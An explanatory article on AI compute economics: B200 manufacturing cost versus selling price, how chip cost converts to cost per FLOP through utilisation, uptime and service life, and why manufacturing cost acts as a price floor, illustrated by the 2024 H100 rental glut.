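# Manufacturing cost per FLOP as a floor on the price of AI compute

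## What a buyer of AI compute pays for

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, chip packages that combine circuits for parallel arithmetic with fast memory of their own. Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU are accelerators. A company can buy them outright or rent time on somebody else's, and the bill is large either way. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI progress.)

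An accelerator sells for several times what it costs to make, and for Nvidia's chips, most of the difference goes to Nvidia. Any forecast of what it will cost to train a model in five years depends partly on whether that will last.

### Operations and the chips that perform them

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the form computers use for quantities with a fractional part. A training run takes a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two units differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten thousand such chips just under twelve days. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a figure in FLOP/s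 means little without the number format.

The arithmetic happens on the logic die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer. The B200 has two of these dies, each about 800 square millimetres. Next to them sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and deliver them fast enough that the logic does not sit idle. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. Another manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the dies and memory into one unit with tiny silicon bridges. If the finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost as well.

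### Who gets paid

Several companies earn money from an accelerator before anyone uses it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on silicon. It sells them to the memory makers and to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, pays for wafers, memory and packaging and sells the finished accelerators. A server builder such as Foxconn puts them into machines along with processors, power supplies and cooling. A cloud company buys the machines, finds a building and a grid connection for them, and rents them out by the hour. The AI developer is the final customer and uses the machines to train a model.

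Some companies fill several roles in this chain. Google designs the TPU, runs most of its TPUs in its own data centres and trains its own models on them, so some of the sales in the chain never happen.

Each seller's price is the next buyer's cost, so "cost" is meaningful only when it is clear whose cost it is. The amounts also differ greatly between stages of the supply chain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes the analyst Stacy Rasgon, who estimated that the foundry receives only 2.5% to 3% of the capital spent on a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt.

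### One B200

Manufacturing cost here means what the chip designer pays its suppliers for one working accelerator. It includes the suppliers' profits but not the designer's profit or its spending on research and software.

Nvidia does not publish the manufacturing cost of any chip, so outsiders have to estimate it from the costs of the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the following estimate.

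| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 (the remainder) |
| **Total** | **about $6,400** |

The die that does the computing is one of the cheaper parts. Epoch estimates that TSMC's customers pay about $17,000 for a wafer, which has room for roughly 65 dies of this size. If 60% of them work, each working die costs a little under $450. The 192 gigabytes of memory, at about $15 per gigabyte, cost about $2,900.

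The third line of the table is the cost of packages that fail their test, which Nvidia isn't billed for separately. Dies and memory together cost $3,800 per package. If only 80% of packages pass, the cost per good package rises to $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750, and the extra $950 is the cost of the failures. Epoch AI assumes a pass rate anywhere between 65% and 95%, so this is the least certain part of the estimate, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

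Epoch treated the other uncertain inputs the same way, repeatedly drawing each at random from a plausible range and adding up the results. gentic.news' *Nvidia B200 costs $6,400 to produce* gives the range for the total as $5,700 to $7,300. An analyst at Raymond James had earlier estimated about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. The closeness of the two estimates is only slightly reassuring, because both are outsiders' guesses about private contracts. Memory is the main cost to watch, because each buyer negotiates its own HBM price and HBM's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% two years later, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

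The selling price is $30,000 to $40,000. That range comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who stated it publicly and later said prices would vary because Nvidia would not be selling just the chip.

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after manufacturing cost. If *m* stands for the margin, then *m* = (price − cost) / price, and rearranging gives

price = cost / (1 − *m*).

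If a B200 costs $6,400 to make and the margin is 80%, its price is $32,000, or five times the cost. Margin is measured as a share of the price, so an 80% margin is equivalent to a 400% mark-up on cost. Given the ranges for cost and price, the margin could be as low as 76% (a cost of $7,300 and a price of $30,000) or as high as 86% (a cost of $5,700 and a price of $40,000).

Nvidia's overall gross margin is somewhat lower. It reported 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and it expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The likely reason, which Huang hinted at, is that most of the company's accelerators ship in boards, servers and racks, and Nvidia probably marks up the other components by less. Treating the B200 as a standalone $35,000 product is therefore a slight but useful simplification.

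Part of the margin also covers development costs. According to Huang, Nvidia has spent more than $10 billion developing its modern chip designs. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units (the B200's generation) that Epoch assumes in its cost model, that would add about $2,000 per unit. This is almost a third of the $6,400 manufacturing cost, but only about 6% of the $35,000 price.

### Chip, data centre, hour

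"The price of a GPU" (graphics processing unit, an older name still used for Nvidia's accelerators) may mean any of three things: the purchase price of the chip, as above; the capital cost per chip of a data centre in which the chip can run; or the rent for one chip for one hour.

To train a model, an accelerator needs a server around it, a fast network to thousands of others, storage, a building, cooling and power. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the price of an H100 server for a large cloud company at about $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and the rest included. The server holds eight accelerators, so these prices come to $24,000 and $31,000 per accelerator. Their corresponding figures for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the B200's family, are $3.1 million and $3.9 million, or $43,000 and $54,000 per accelerator.

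The owner also pays for the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the same proportion holds for a GB200 rack, the $54,000 per chip rises to about $80,000. That may be somewhat high, since Epoch's May 2026 model of a one-gigawatt site with GB200 racks has an upfront cost of $38 billion. The $6,400 that Nvidia pays its suppliers for a B200 is roughly 8% of what an owner spends to get one running.

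Newer chips cost more, though each also does more computation. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at roughly $9.1 million per rack. With 72 accelerators per rack, the whole site costs more than $180,000 per accelerator.

Many AI developers never see these sums, because they rent. To convert a capital cost into an hourly one, the owner has to decide how long the hardware will last and what return the money should earn. Epoch AI assumes that every dollar spent on servers and networking costs the owner 24 cents a year. At that rate, a $54,000 GB200 accelerator costs about $13,000 a year, or $1.48 an hour whether or not anyone is using it, before the building and electricity are included. The annual cost depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. Epoch's one-gigawatt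 site costs $8.5 billion a year in the main version of the model, $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Running costs matter far less, at $0.9 billion a year.

Rent varies by customer and over time. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an hourly average of rental prices across the cloud market. An H100 averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.90 in August 2025. Patel and Nishball, also in August 2025, used a cost of $1.42 an hour, before any profit for the cloud provider. The average renter that month therefore paid about twice what the hour cost to provide. Customers on term contracts paid only $1.50 to $2.00, which left the provider very little profit.

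Published rental prices for the B200 vary widely. SemiAnalysis shows $3.68 an hour in a table dated April 2026, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for 28 November. Rents rose steeply in between. In the autumn, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported a finding by the venture capital firm a16z that B200 rents had risen 120% since January. But some of the difference must come from the method. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) has a November median of only $5.45 for the newest generation of chips, a group that includes a cheaper consumer card as well as the B200. A B200 rental price is of little use without its date and the name of the index.

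The purchase price, the capital cost and the rent can also move independently. H100 rents rose by about 35% during 2026, according to the same a16z data, although the chip was four years old and its manufacturing cost had not changed. Manufacturing cost directly affects the purchase price, but it is only one part of the rent, which also covers networking, buildings, electricity, borrowing and the cloud provider's profit.

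### The question

If a rival designer matched the B200, or the large cloud companies shifted to their own chips, competition could force Nvidia to sell at close to what it pays its suppliers. How cheap could a unit of training compute then become?

The formula gives a price of $6,400 for the B200 chip alone, instead of $32,000. But an AI developer is buying FLOP, and pricing those also requires the chip's speed, its working life and the share of its time spent on useful arithmetic. It also matters whether anyone would keep making B200s at $6,400.

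Knowing what a buyer pays for matters most to people who forecast the cost of training. Epoch estimates that computation per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s. The H100 sold for six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch measures this trend in selling prices, so it reflects changes in sellers' margins as well as technical progress. If margins fell, compute would get cheaper for a while even without technical progress, until the price settled somewhere near cost. A forecaster who extrapolated the past trend would not predict that drop or where it would end.

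Researchers who model how cheaper and more plentiful hardware could speed up AI progress also have to assume some limit on how much compute a given budget can buy. The price of compute matters to governments too, because several of them attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above that threshold.

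## From the cost of one chip to the cost of one FLOP

A B200 costs $35,000 to buy and $6,400 to make. Dividing either figure by the number of useful operations the chip performs before its owner retires it gives the corresponding cost per operation.

Counting those operations takes four numbers. The peak speed is the most FLOP/s the chip can perform. A real training run achieves only part of the peak, and that part is the utilisation. Peak speed times utilisation is therefore the speed at which the chip does useful work while a run is going. But chips also stand idle between runs, wait for repairs and repeat work after a crash, so the next factor is the share of time in use. Multiplying by the service life in seconds then turns an average speed into a total:

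cost per FLOP = cost per good chip / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × share of time in use × service life in seconds).

The $6,400 already allows for failed parts, so the formula needs no separate term for them.

### A B200 from delivery to retirement

Nvidia sells the B200 on a board of eight, the HGX B200, and lists the board's 16-bit speed as 36 PFLOPS (36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. That figure includes a theoretical doubling from sparsity, a feature that ordinary training does not use. Without it, the peak is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which matches the "dense" speed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

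Suppose training runs achieve 40% of this peak, the chip is in use 80% of the time, and it lasts four years (126 million seconds).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, dense 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| × 40% utilisation | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| × 80% of time in use | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| × four years | 9.1 × 10²² FLOP |

At manufacturing cost, a dollar buys 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At a price of $35,000 it buys 2.6 × 10¹⁸.

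A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use up the entire four-year working lives of about 5,500 B200s, which cost $35 million to make and about $190 million to buy. Nobody spends four years training one model, and finishing in 100 days would take about 80,000 B200s, which cost more than $500 million to make and $2.8 billion to buy. The run would use 100 of the 1,461 days those chips last, so its share of the purchase price would still be about $190 million, but somebody has to spend the full $2.8 billion before it can start.

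Both shares cover only the chips and exclude servers, networking, buildings, electricity and financing. An owner who borrows the purchase price at 10% and repays it in four equal yearly instalments pays 26% more than the price.

### Utilisation in real training runs

Engineers measure utilisation by calculating how many operations the model's mathematics requires, dividing by the number of chips and the time taken, and comparing the result with the chip's peak rate. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Operations that a chip repeats to save memory don't count.

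*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a target of more than 40%. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers exceeded that on the GB200, training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, at 1,048 TFLOP/s per chip (a TFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s). That is 47% of the B200's dense 16-bit peak, or 42% of the 2,500 TFLOP/s peak that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives for the GB200. On the older H100, they reached 368 TFLOP/s, or 37% of its peak.

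The chips' maker ran these benchmarks with software it had tuned for them. A customer's full-length run achieved much lower utilisation. The American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that utilisation during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, was 21% in steady running and 18% on average.

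Part of the reason is that Beam and DeepSeek-V3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the remaining arithmetic is split into small pieces that keep the chip's circuits less busy, and tokens have to travel between the chips that hold different experts. According to Nvidia's engineers, that traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. Matrix multiplication, the work accelerators do fastest, took less than half of the time for DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70% for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token.

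The 40% assumption therefore fits a well-tuned run. Some companies will do better than Reflection did on its first attempt, but 20% is clearly possible even with modern hardware and competent engineers.

### Share of time in use

Reflection also measured Beam's goodput, the share of elapsed time that went into productive training. Goodput was 77.0% over 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, and rose to 92.3% after engineers fixed the main problems. Multiplying the steady utilisation of 21% by 77% gives 16% of peak, half of the 32% in the worked example. At that rate, the chip cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run doubles to about $70 million at manufacturing cost, or $380 million at the selling price.

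Clusters lose computing time partly because thousands of chips work in step, so one fault can stop them all. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Smaller clusters tend to be interrupted less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 B200s between August and December 2025 and analyses only ten identified GPU failures. In 73 days of training sessions on that cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server had to be left out.

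Owners can keep spare servers to replace broken ones, but then the spares sit idle. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They found that each server was available 99.5% of the time, but projected that a larger system would need 5% to 20% more capacity to keep running through failures.

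Idle time from lack of work can raise the cost per FLOP more than breakdowns do. Delta's A100s had a utilisation of around 51%, and its H100s, which were newly installed, had 20%. Delta is a university machine and a poor guide to an AI company that can fill any gap with experiments or customers' requests, but the assumed 80% depends on having that other work ready.

### Service life

An accelerator can keep working for much longer than four years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli also calculates that Delta's operators physically replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only about two cards, but both rates are far below the 9% a year that people often derive from Meta's stoppages. Most of those stoppages required a restart but no new card.

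The opposite claim, that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most, has a weak source. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google architect, probably from a paid interview. He compares it with Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, where more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section survived three years. Newer chips draw more power, so they may wear out sooner.

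Chips usually become obsolete before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that where electricity is the limit, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use to earn several times as much. Chips stop being used for frontier training, meaning the largest runs of their day, even earlier. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest. For five designs since the V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A chip bought a year after release has a year less, so a four-year life is a generous assumption if only frontier training counts. It is a cautious one if the chip goes on to do other useful work, which should then bear part of its cost.

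Company accounts point to a longer life. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that the big cloud companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now do so over five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry has accused the industry of understating its depreciation by $176 billion over three years. Cooper is not persuaded, since two companies can plan to replace the same machine at different times. The accounts are weak evidence for a cost per FLOP because these lives cover servers of all kinds.

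Spreading the cost evenly over the years is also flawed because it values a FLOP in the chip's last year the same as one in its first. According to Zeoli, the hourly rent of an A100 has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. Allocating the cost in proportion to a rent that falls at this rate would raise the share for a run on new chips by about 45%, from $35 million to $51 million. Frontier runs mostly use new chips, so the correction would apply to them, but it isn't reliable because H100 rents rose in 2026.

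### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the worked example. The cost range is Epoch's range for the B200, and the peak-speed range runs from the B200's figure to the GB200's.

| Input | Range | Chip share of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, at manufacturing cost | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service life | 2.3 to 6 years | $61 million to $23 million | 2.6 |
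| Utilisation | 20% to 50% | $70 million to $28 million | 2.5 |
| Share of time in use | 50% to 95% | $56 million to $30 million | 1.9 |
| Manufacturing cost | $5,700 to $7,300 | $31 million to $40 million | 1.3 |
| Peak speed | 2.25 to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $35 million to $32 million | 1.1 |

Service life and utilisation affect the cost per FLOP about equally, and their order depends on the ranges chosen. If the maximum life were five years, utilisation would come first. The uncertainty in the B200's manufacturing cost, discussed in the previous section, has little effect by comparison. But using a $35,000 price instead of the manufacturing cost multiplies the cost per FLOP by 5.5, more than any row of the table does.

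The share is about $220 million if every input is at its worst and $13 million if every input is at its best, but neither extreme is likely. If the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly $25 million to $110 million, with a midpoint near $53 million. The $35 million in the worked example is therefore on the optimistic side, mainly because its 40% and 80% inputs are both towards the favourable end of their ranges.

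Some of this uncertainty disappears in comparisons. If a chip's price falls by half and nothing else changes, its cost per FLOP falls by half at any utilisation and any service life.

### Smaller numbers and advertised speeds

The worked example uses 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's peak dense throughput doubles to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and again to 9 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. If a model could be trained entirely in 4-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, each FLOP would cost a quarter as much.

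The gain from a faster format is easy to count twice. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports the utilisation of its 8-bit runs against the 16-bit peak, so that all its runs share one scale, and *Format-Aware Fusion* does the same for 4-bit runs. On that scale, a faster format shows up as higher utilisation. The 368 TFLOP/s that Nvidia's engineers got from an H100 in 8-bit training is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 19% of its 8-bit peak. Using the 37% with the 8-bit peak in the formula would give half the true cost per FLOP. The safest input is the achieved speed in FLOP/s, because it doesn't depend on a choice of peak.

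The real gain is smaller than the peaks suggest, because only part of the work speeds up. If matrix multiplication takes half of the training time, doubling its speed shortens the run by a quarter, and quadrupling it by three eighths. (Smaller numbers also take less time to move between chips, so the saving can be somewhat larger.)

Lower precision can also make the model worse. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Its error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. A small gap opened late in training, but using higher precision for the final stretch narrowed it. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and finds that some layers have to stay in higher precision. The 12-billion-parameter run took about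 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of the run priced here. 4-bit training is therefore promising at frontier scale, but no published result has proven it there.

Epoch AI avoids having to choose a number format by multiplying each chip's peak speed in a format by the number of bits in that format. A B200 then scores 3.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in all three formats. This works less well for its successor, the B300, which has 1.5 times the B200's dense 4-bit speed but is no faster at 16-bit.

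Sparsity is a simpler source of error. A chip with this feature can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and its maker may advertise the speed it would then reach. Nvidia's A100 goes from 156 to 312 TFLOP/s in one format, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025). A model in ordinary training doesn't have its zeros arranged like that. The HGX B200's data sheet implies a sparse speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and using that figure halves the calculated cost per 16-bit FLOP without making ordinary training any faster.

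### When memory sets the speed

The B200's memory delivers 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 280 operations on each byte it reads to run at its 16-bit peak. Training and reading a user's prompt come closer to that ratio, because the chip handles many tokens at once and reuses each parameter for all of them. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that this amounts to one operation per byte for a single user.

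Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters on one B200, using the worked example's assumptions of four years and 80%, the manufacturing cost of reading a million input tokens at 40% utilisation is about one cent. Writing a million tokens for a single user takes the same number of operations but costs about $1.11, because utilisation falls to about a third of 1%.

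Companies close most of this gap by serving many users at once, so that loading the parameters once produces a token for each user. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which models the cost of running AI systems, assumes that an H100 reaches 45% of its peak when reading input and 30% when writing output. For the older A100, the figures are 38% and 18%.

A cost per FLOP based on peak speed doesn't account for memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth. If it costs more than the H100, its cost per FLOP is higher, even though it can generate text up to 43% faster when memory bandwidth is the limit.

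### Nvidia's case for cost per token

Nvidia argues that buyers should ignore FLOP per dollar and compare the cost per token, which is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, running on the H200 and on the GB300, a newer version of the GB200.

| | H200 | GB300 | Ratio as Nvidia gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.41 | $2.65 | 2× |
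| Peak PFLOPS per dollar of hourly cost | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2× |
| Tokens per second per chip | 90 | 6,000 | 65× |
| Cost per million tokens | $4.20 | $0.12 | 35× lower |

The FLOP row appears to mix formats. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 4 PFLOPS for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and dividing that by $1.41 gives the 2.8 in the table. To reach 5.6, a GB300 needs about 15 PFLOPS, which it can only achieve with 4-bit numbers. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 delivers 1.2 to 1.35 times as much per dollar as the H200, so a buyer who compared them on 16-bit FLOP would miss nearly all of the difference that Nvidia reports. Most of that difference must come from other things, which Nvidia says include 4-bit numbers, faster links between chips and better software.

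Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer this measure, because some of its competitors' chips offer more peak computation per dollar. Its 35-fold figure comes from its own analysis and a SemiAnalysis benchmark of a single model. The argument is still right for serving customers, since a company that sells tokens should care what a token costs.

For pretraining, FLOP remain the better unit. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP beforehand from the number of active parameters and tokens, and the total is the same whichever chip is used. The cost of a token depends on the model, the length of the text and how quickly the user wants an answer, so it can't be used to compare training runs of different sizes and years.

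### When cheaper FLOP do not make training cheaper

Even in pretraining, the chip with the lowest cost per FLOP doesn't always give the lowest total cost. A rival chip with half the B200's speed at a third of its price, about $11,700, would cost a third less per FLOP. But on the previous section's figures, the server, network and building around a $35,000 B200 add about $45,000. If each rival chip needs as much around it, the two needed to match one B200 would cost about $113,000 in total, compared with $80,000 for the B200. The rival saves money only if its server, network and building cost less than about $28,000 per chip.

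Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, lower utilisation, which raises the cost of each FLOP. Yet Nvidia's engineers cite recent models of this type that cost about a tenth as much to train as conventional models of equal quality, because they need far fewer operations. In these comparisons, the design with the lower cost per FLOP is more expensive to train.

The risk with 4-bit training is that each FLOP is cheaper but contributes less to the model's quality. If a model trained in 4-bit arithmetic needs 20% more tokens to match one trained at higher precision, it also needs 20% more FLOP, which cancels out a one-sixth reduction in cost per FLOP.

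Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, fits the formula least well. The model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, so much of the work is memory-bound. Beam's reinforcement learning occupied 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. The 21.9 days for which Reflection reported its goodput used less than half as much chip time. For a model trained this way, a chip with cheaper arithmetic but slower memory could lower the cost per FLOP and still raise the cost of training.

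## In what sense manufacturing cost is a floor

If Nvidia sold B200s at manufacturing cost, the chip's contribution to the cost per FLOP would fall by more than four fifths. But the price wouldn't necessarily stop falling at manufacturing cost, or be able to stay there. A chip's owner may rent it out for too little to recover what it cost to make, and a designer that only ever recovered its manufacturing cost couldn't pay for its next design.

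People use the word "floor" for at least four different costs. Each affects a different decision, and some of those decisions change prices much sooner than others.

| Cost | Decision that depends on it | When it limits the price |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost of a chip already built | Whether the owner keeps it switched on | Within days or months |
| Manufacturing cost of one more chip | Whether the designer orders another batch | After a year or so, once unsold stock is gone |
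| Average cost, including research and software | Whether the designer develops a successor | Over several years |
| Cost of the newest chip that does the same work | Whether a buyer still wants the older chip | Once the newer chip is easy to get |

### What it costs to keep an H100 running

The H100 is a better example here than the B200 because it has been on the market long enough to go through a shortage and a glut.

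An H100 draws 700 watts. *Unit Economics*, an online guide to the cost of running AI models, doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts to include the rest of the server and the cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. The GPU vendor Spheron puts the monthly electricity bill for 1,000 H100s at $50,800 to $317,500 depending on location, which is 7 to 43 cents per chip-hour.

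An owner without a data centre also pays someone to house the server. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives a market rate of $170 to $200 a month per kilowatt, or 33 to 38 cents an hour for 1.4 kilowatts. It also allows 4% of the purchase price each year for spare parts and support, which adds 14 cents per chip-hour for a $240,000 server with eight H100s. CloudRift and Spheron both have something to sell, but their figures are close enough for this purpose.

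The owner has already paid the remaining costs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* reports a 2023 estimate by Raymond James that an H100 cost $3,320 to make. The owner paid about $31,000 per chip, including the server, network and storage.

| Cost per H100-hour | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.14 |
| Hosting | $0.35 |
| Spare parts and support | $0.14 |
| **Running cost** | **$0.63** |
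| Making the chip ($3,320 over five years) | $0.08 |
| The rest of what the owner paid upfront ($27,900 over five years) | $0.64 |
| **Full cost** | **about $1.35** |

The total leaves out interest, but it is close to the $1.40 an hour that Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, gives for H100s deployed in large numbers and kept for five years. (Patel founded SemiAnalysis.)

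The manufacturing cost, spread over the chip's life, is 8 cents an hour, or 9 cents if the chip lasts four years, which is less than the cost of electricity.

Now suppose the rent falls to 65 cents an hour. After the running cost of 63 cents, the owner has 2 cents left, which covers a quarter of the chip's hourly manufacturing cost and a tiny part of its hourly purchase cost. The owner loses 70 cents an hour by renting out the chip but would lose 72 cents by switching it off, because the purchase price is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. Sunk costs have no bearing on whether to keep the chip running, so the short-run floor is the running cost of 63 cents an hour.

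Even that figure can include sunk costs. An owner who has signed a multi-year hosting contract has to pay the $0.35 whether or not the chip runs. Switching it off would save only the electricity and the spare parts, so the chip is worth running at any rent above $0.28.

### Making one more chip and designing the next one

Manufacturing cost matters to the chip designer, which can still decide whether to spend the money. If B200s sold for $6,000, Nvidia would lose $400 on each one it ordered and would soon stop ordering them. It might sell at that price for a while, because the costs of finished chips and of parts it has promised to buy are sunk.

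Stopping production doesn't immediately raise the price of compute, because the chips already in data centres keep working. The Delta supercomputer's operators, for example, had to replace fewer than 1% of their chips a year. If demand for compute stayed flat, a glut could last for most of the chips' working lives. In practice, growing demand is likely to end it much sooner.

Research and software are further costs. Nvidia's development spending of about $2,000 per chip would bring the B200's average cost to $8,400, excluding software. The development cost per chip depends heavily on volume, since the same total spending would add $10,000 per chip if Nvidia sold only a million.

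Once a chip is designed, the designer can't recover its research spending by refusing a sale, so any sale above manufacturing cost leaves the company better off than no sale. Competition can therefore push the price down to that cost, $6,400, even though every designer then loses money overall. If prices stayed there for years, some designers would stop developing new chips, and those that remained could charge more.

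The price could stay close to manufacturing cost for longer in two situations. First, a company such as Google can pay for chip research out of what it saves by not buying Nvidia's chips, so its chip business doesn't need to make a profit on its own. Second, if chip technology stopped improving, designers would have much less research to pay for.

### The H100 glut of 2024

H100s became available in March 2023. According to Cheah's *$2 H100s*, they first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and then the shortage pushed rents above $8. At $4.70, the owner recovered the investment in less than a year and a half. By the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. By August, a customer who needed only a few chips for days or weeks could get them at auction for $1 to $2.

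The fall from $8 to $2 overstates the price drop for most of the market, because it compares what the most desperate buyers paid in 2023 with auction prices for spare capacity in 2024. SemiAnalysis tracks an average hourly price and the price of one-year contracts, for which it gives the middle half of the range.

| Period | Average hourly price | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
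| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |

By the end of 2024 the hourly price had fallen by 41% and the contract price by about a third. The contract figures matter more because companies rent most of their GPUs on contract.

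Supply grew quickly as Nvidia produced more H100s and shipments that had been delayed by six months or more arrived. At the same time, demand from smaller customers fell. Many start-ups had planned to train models from scratch but found it cheaper to adapt free ones such as Meta's Llama 3. Adapting a model usually takes one server instead of sixteen or more. The largest developers were moving to their own clusters. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed sixteen or more servers to train a model, and that there were more than 50 H100 clusters of at least that size.

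Sunk costs explain the lowest prices. During the shortage, providers had pushed customers into contracts of three to five years at $4 an hour or more, often with at least half of the money upfront. Some providers wanted to avoid repeating the losses they took when GPU rents collapsed after the cryptocurrency boom. A start-up that had finished training its model, or dropped the plan, had a cluster it had already paid for and no longer needed. If the contract included electricity and hosting, leaving the cluster idle saved nothing, so almost any rent was better than none. Cheah describes such start-ups undercutting the main providers to make sure of finding a customer.

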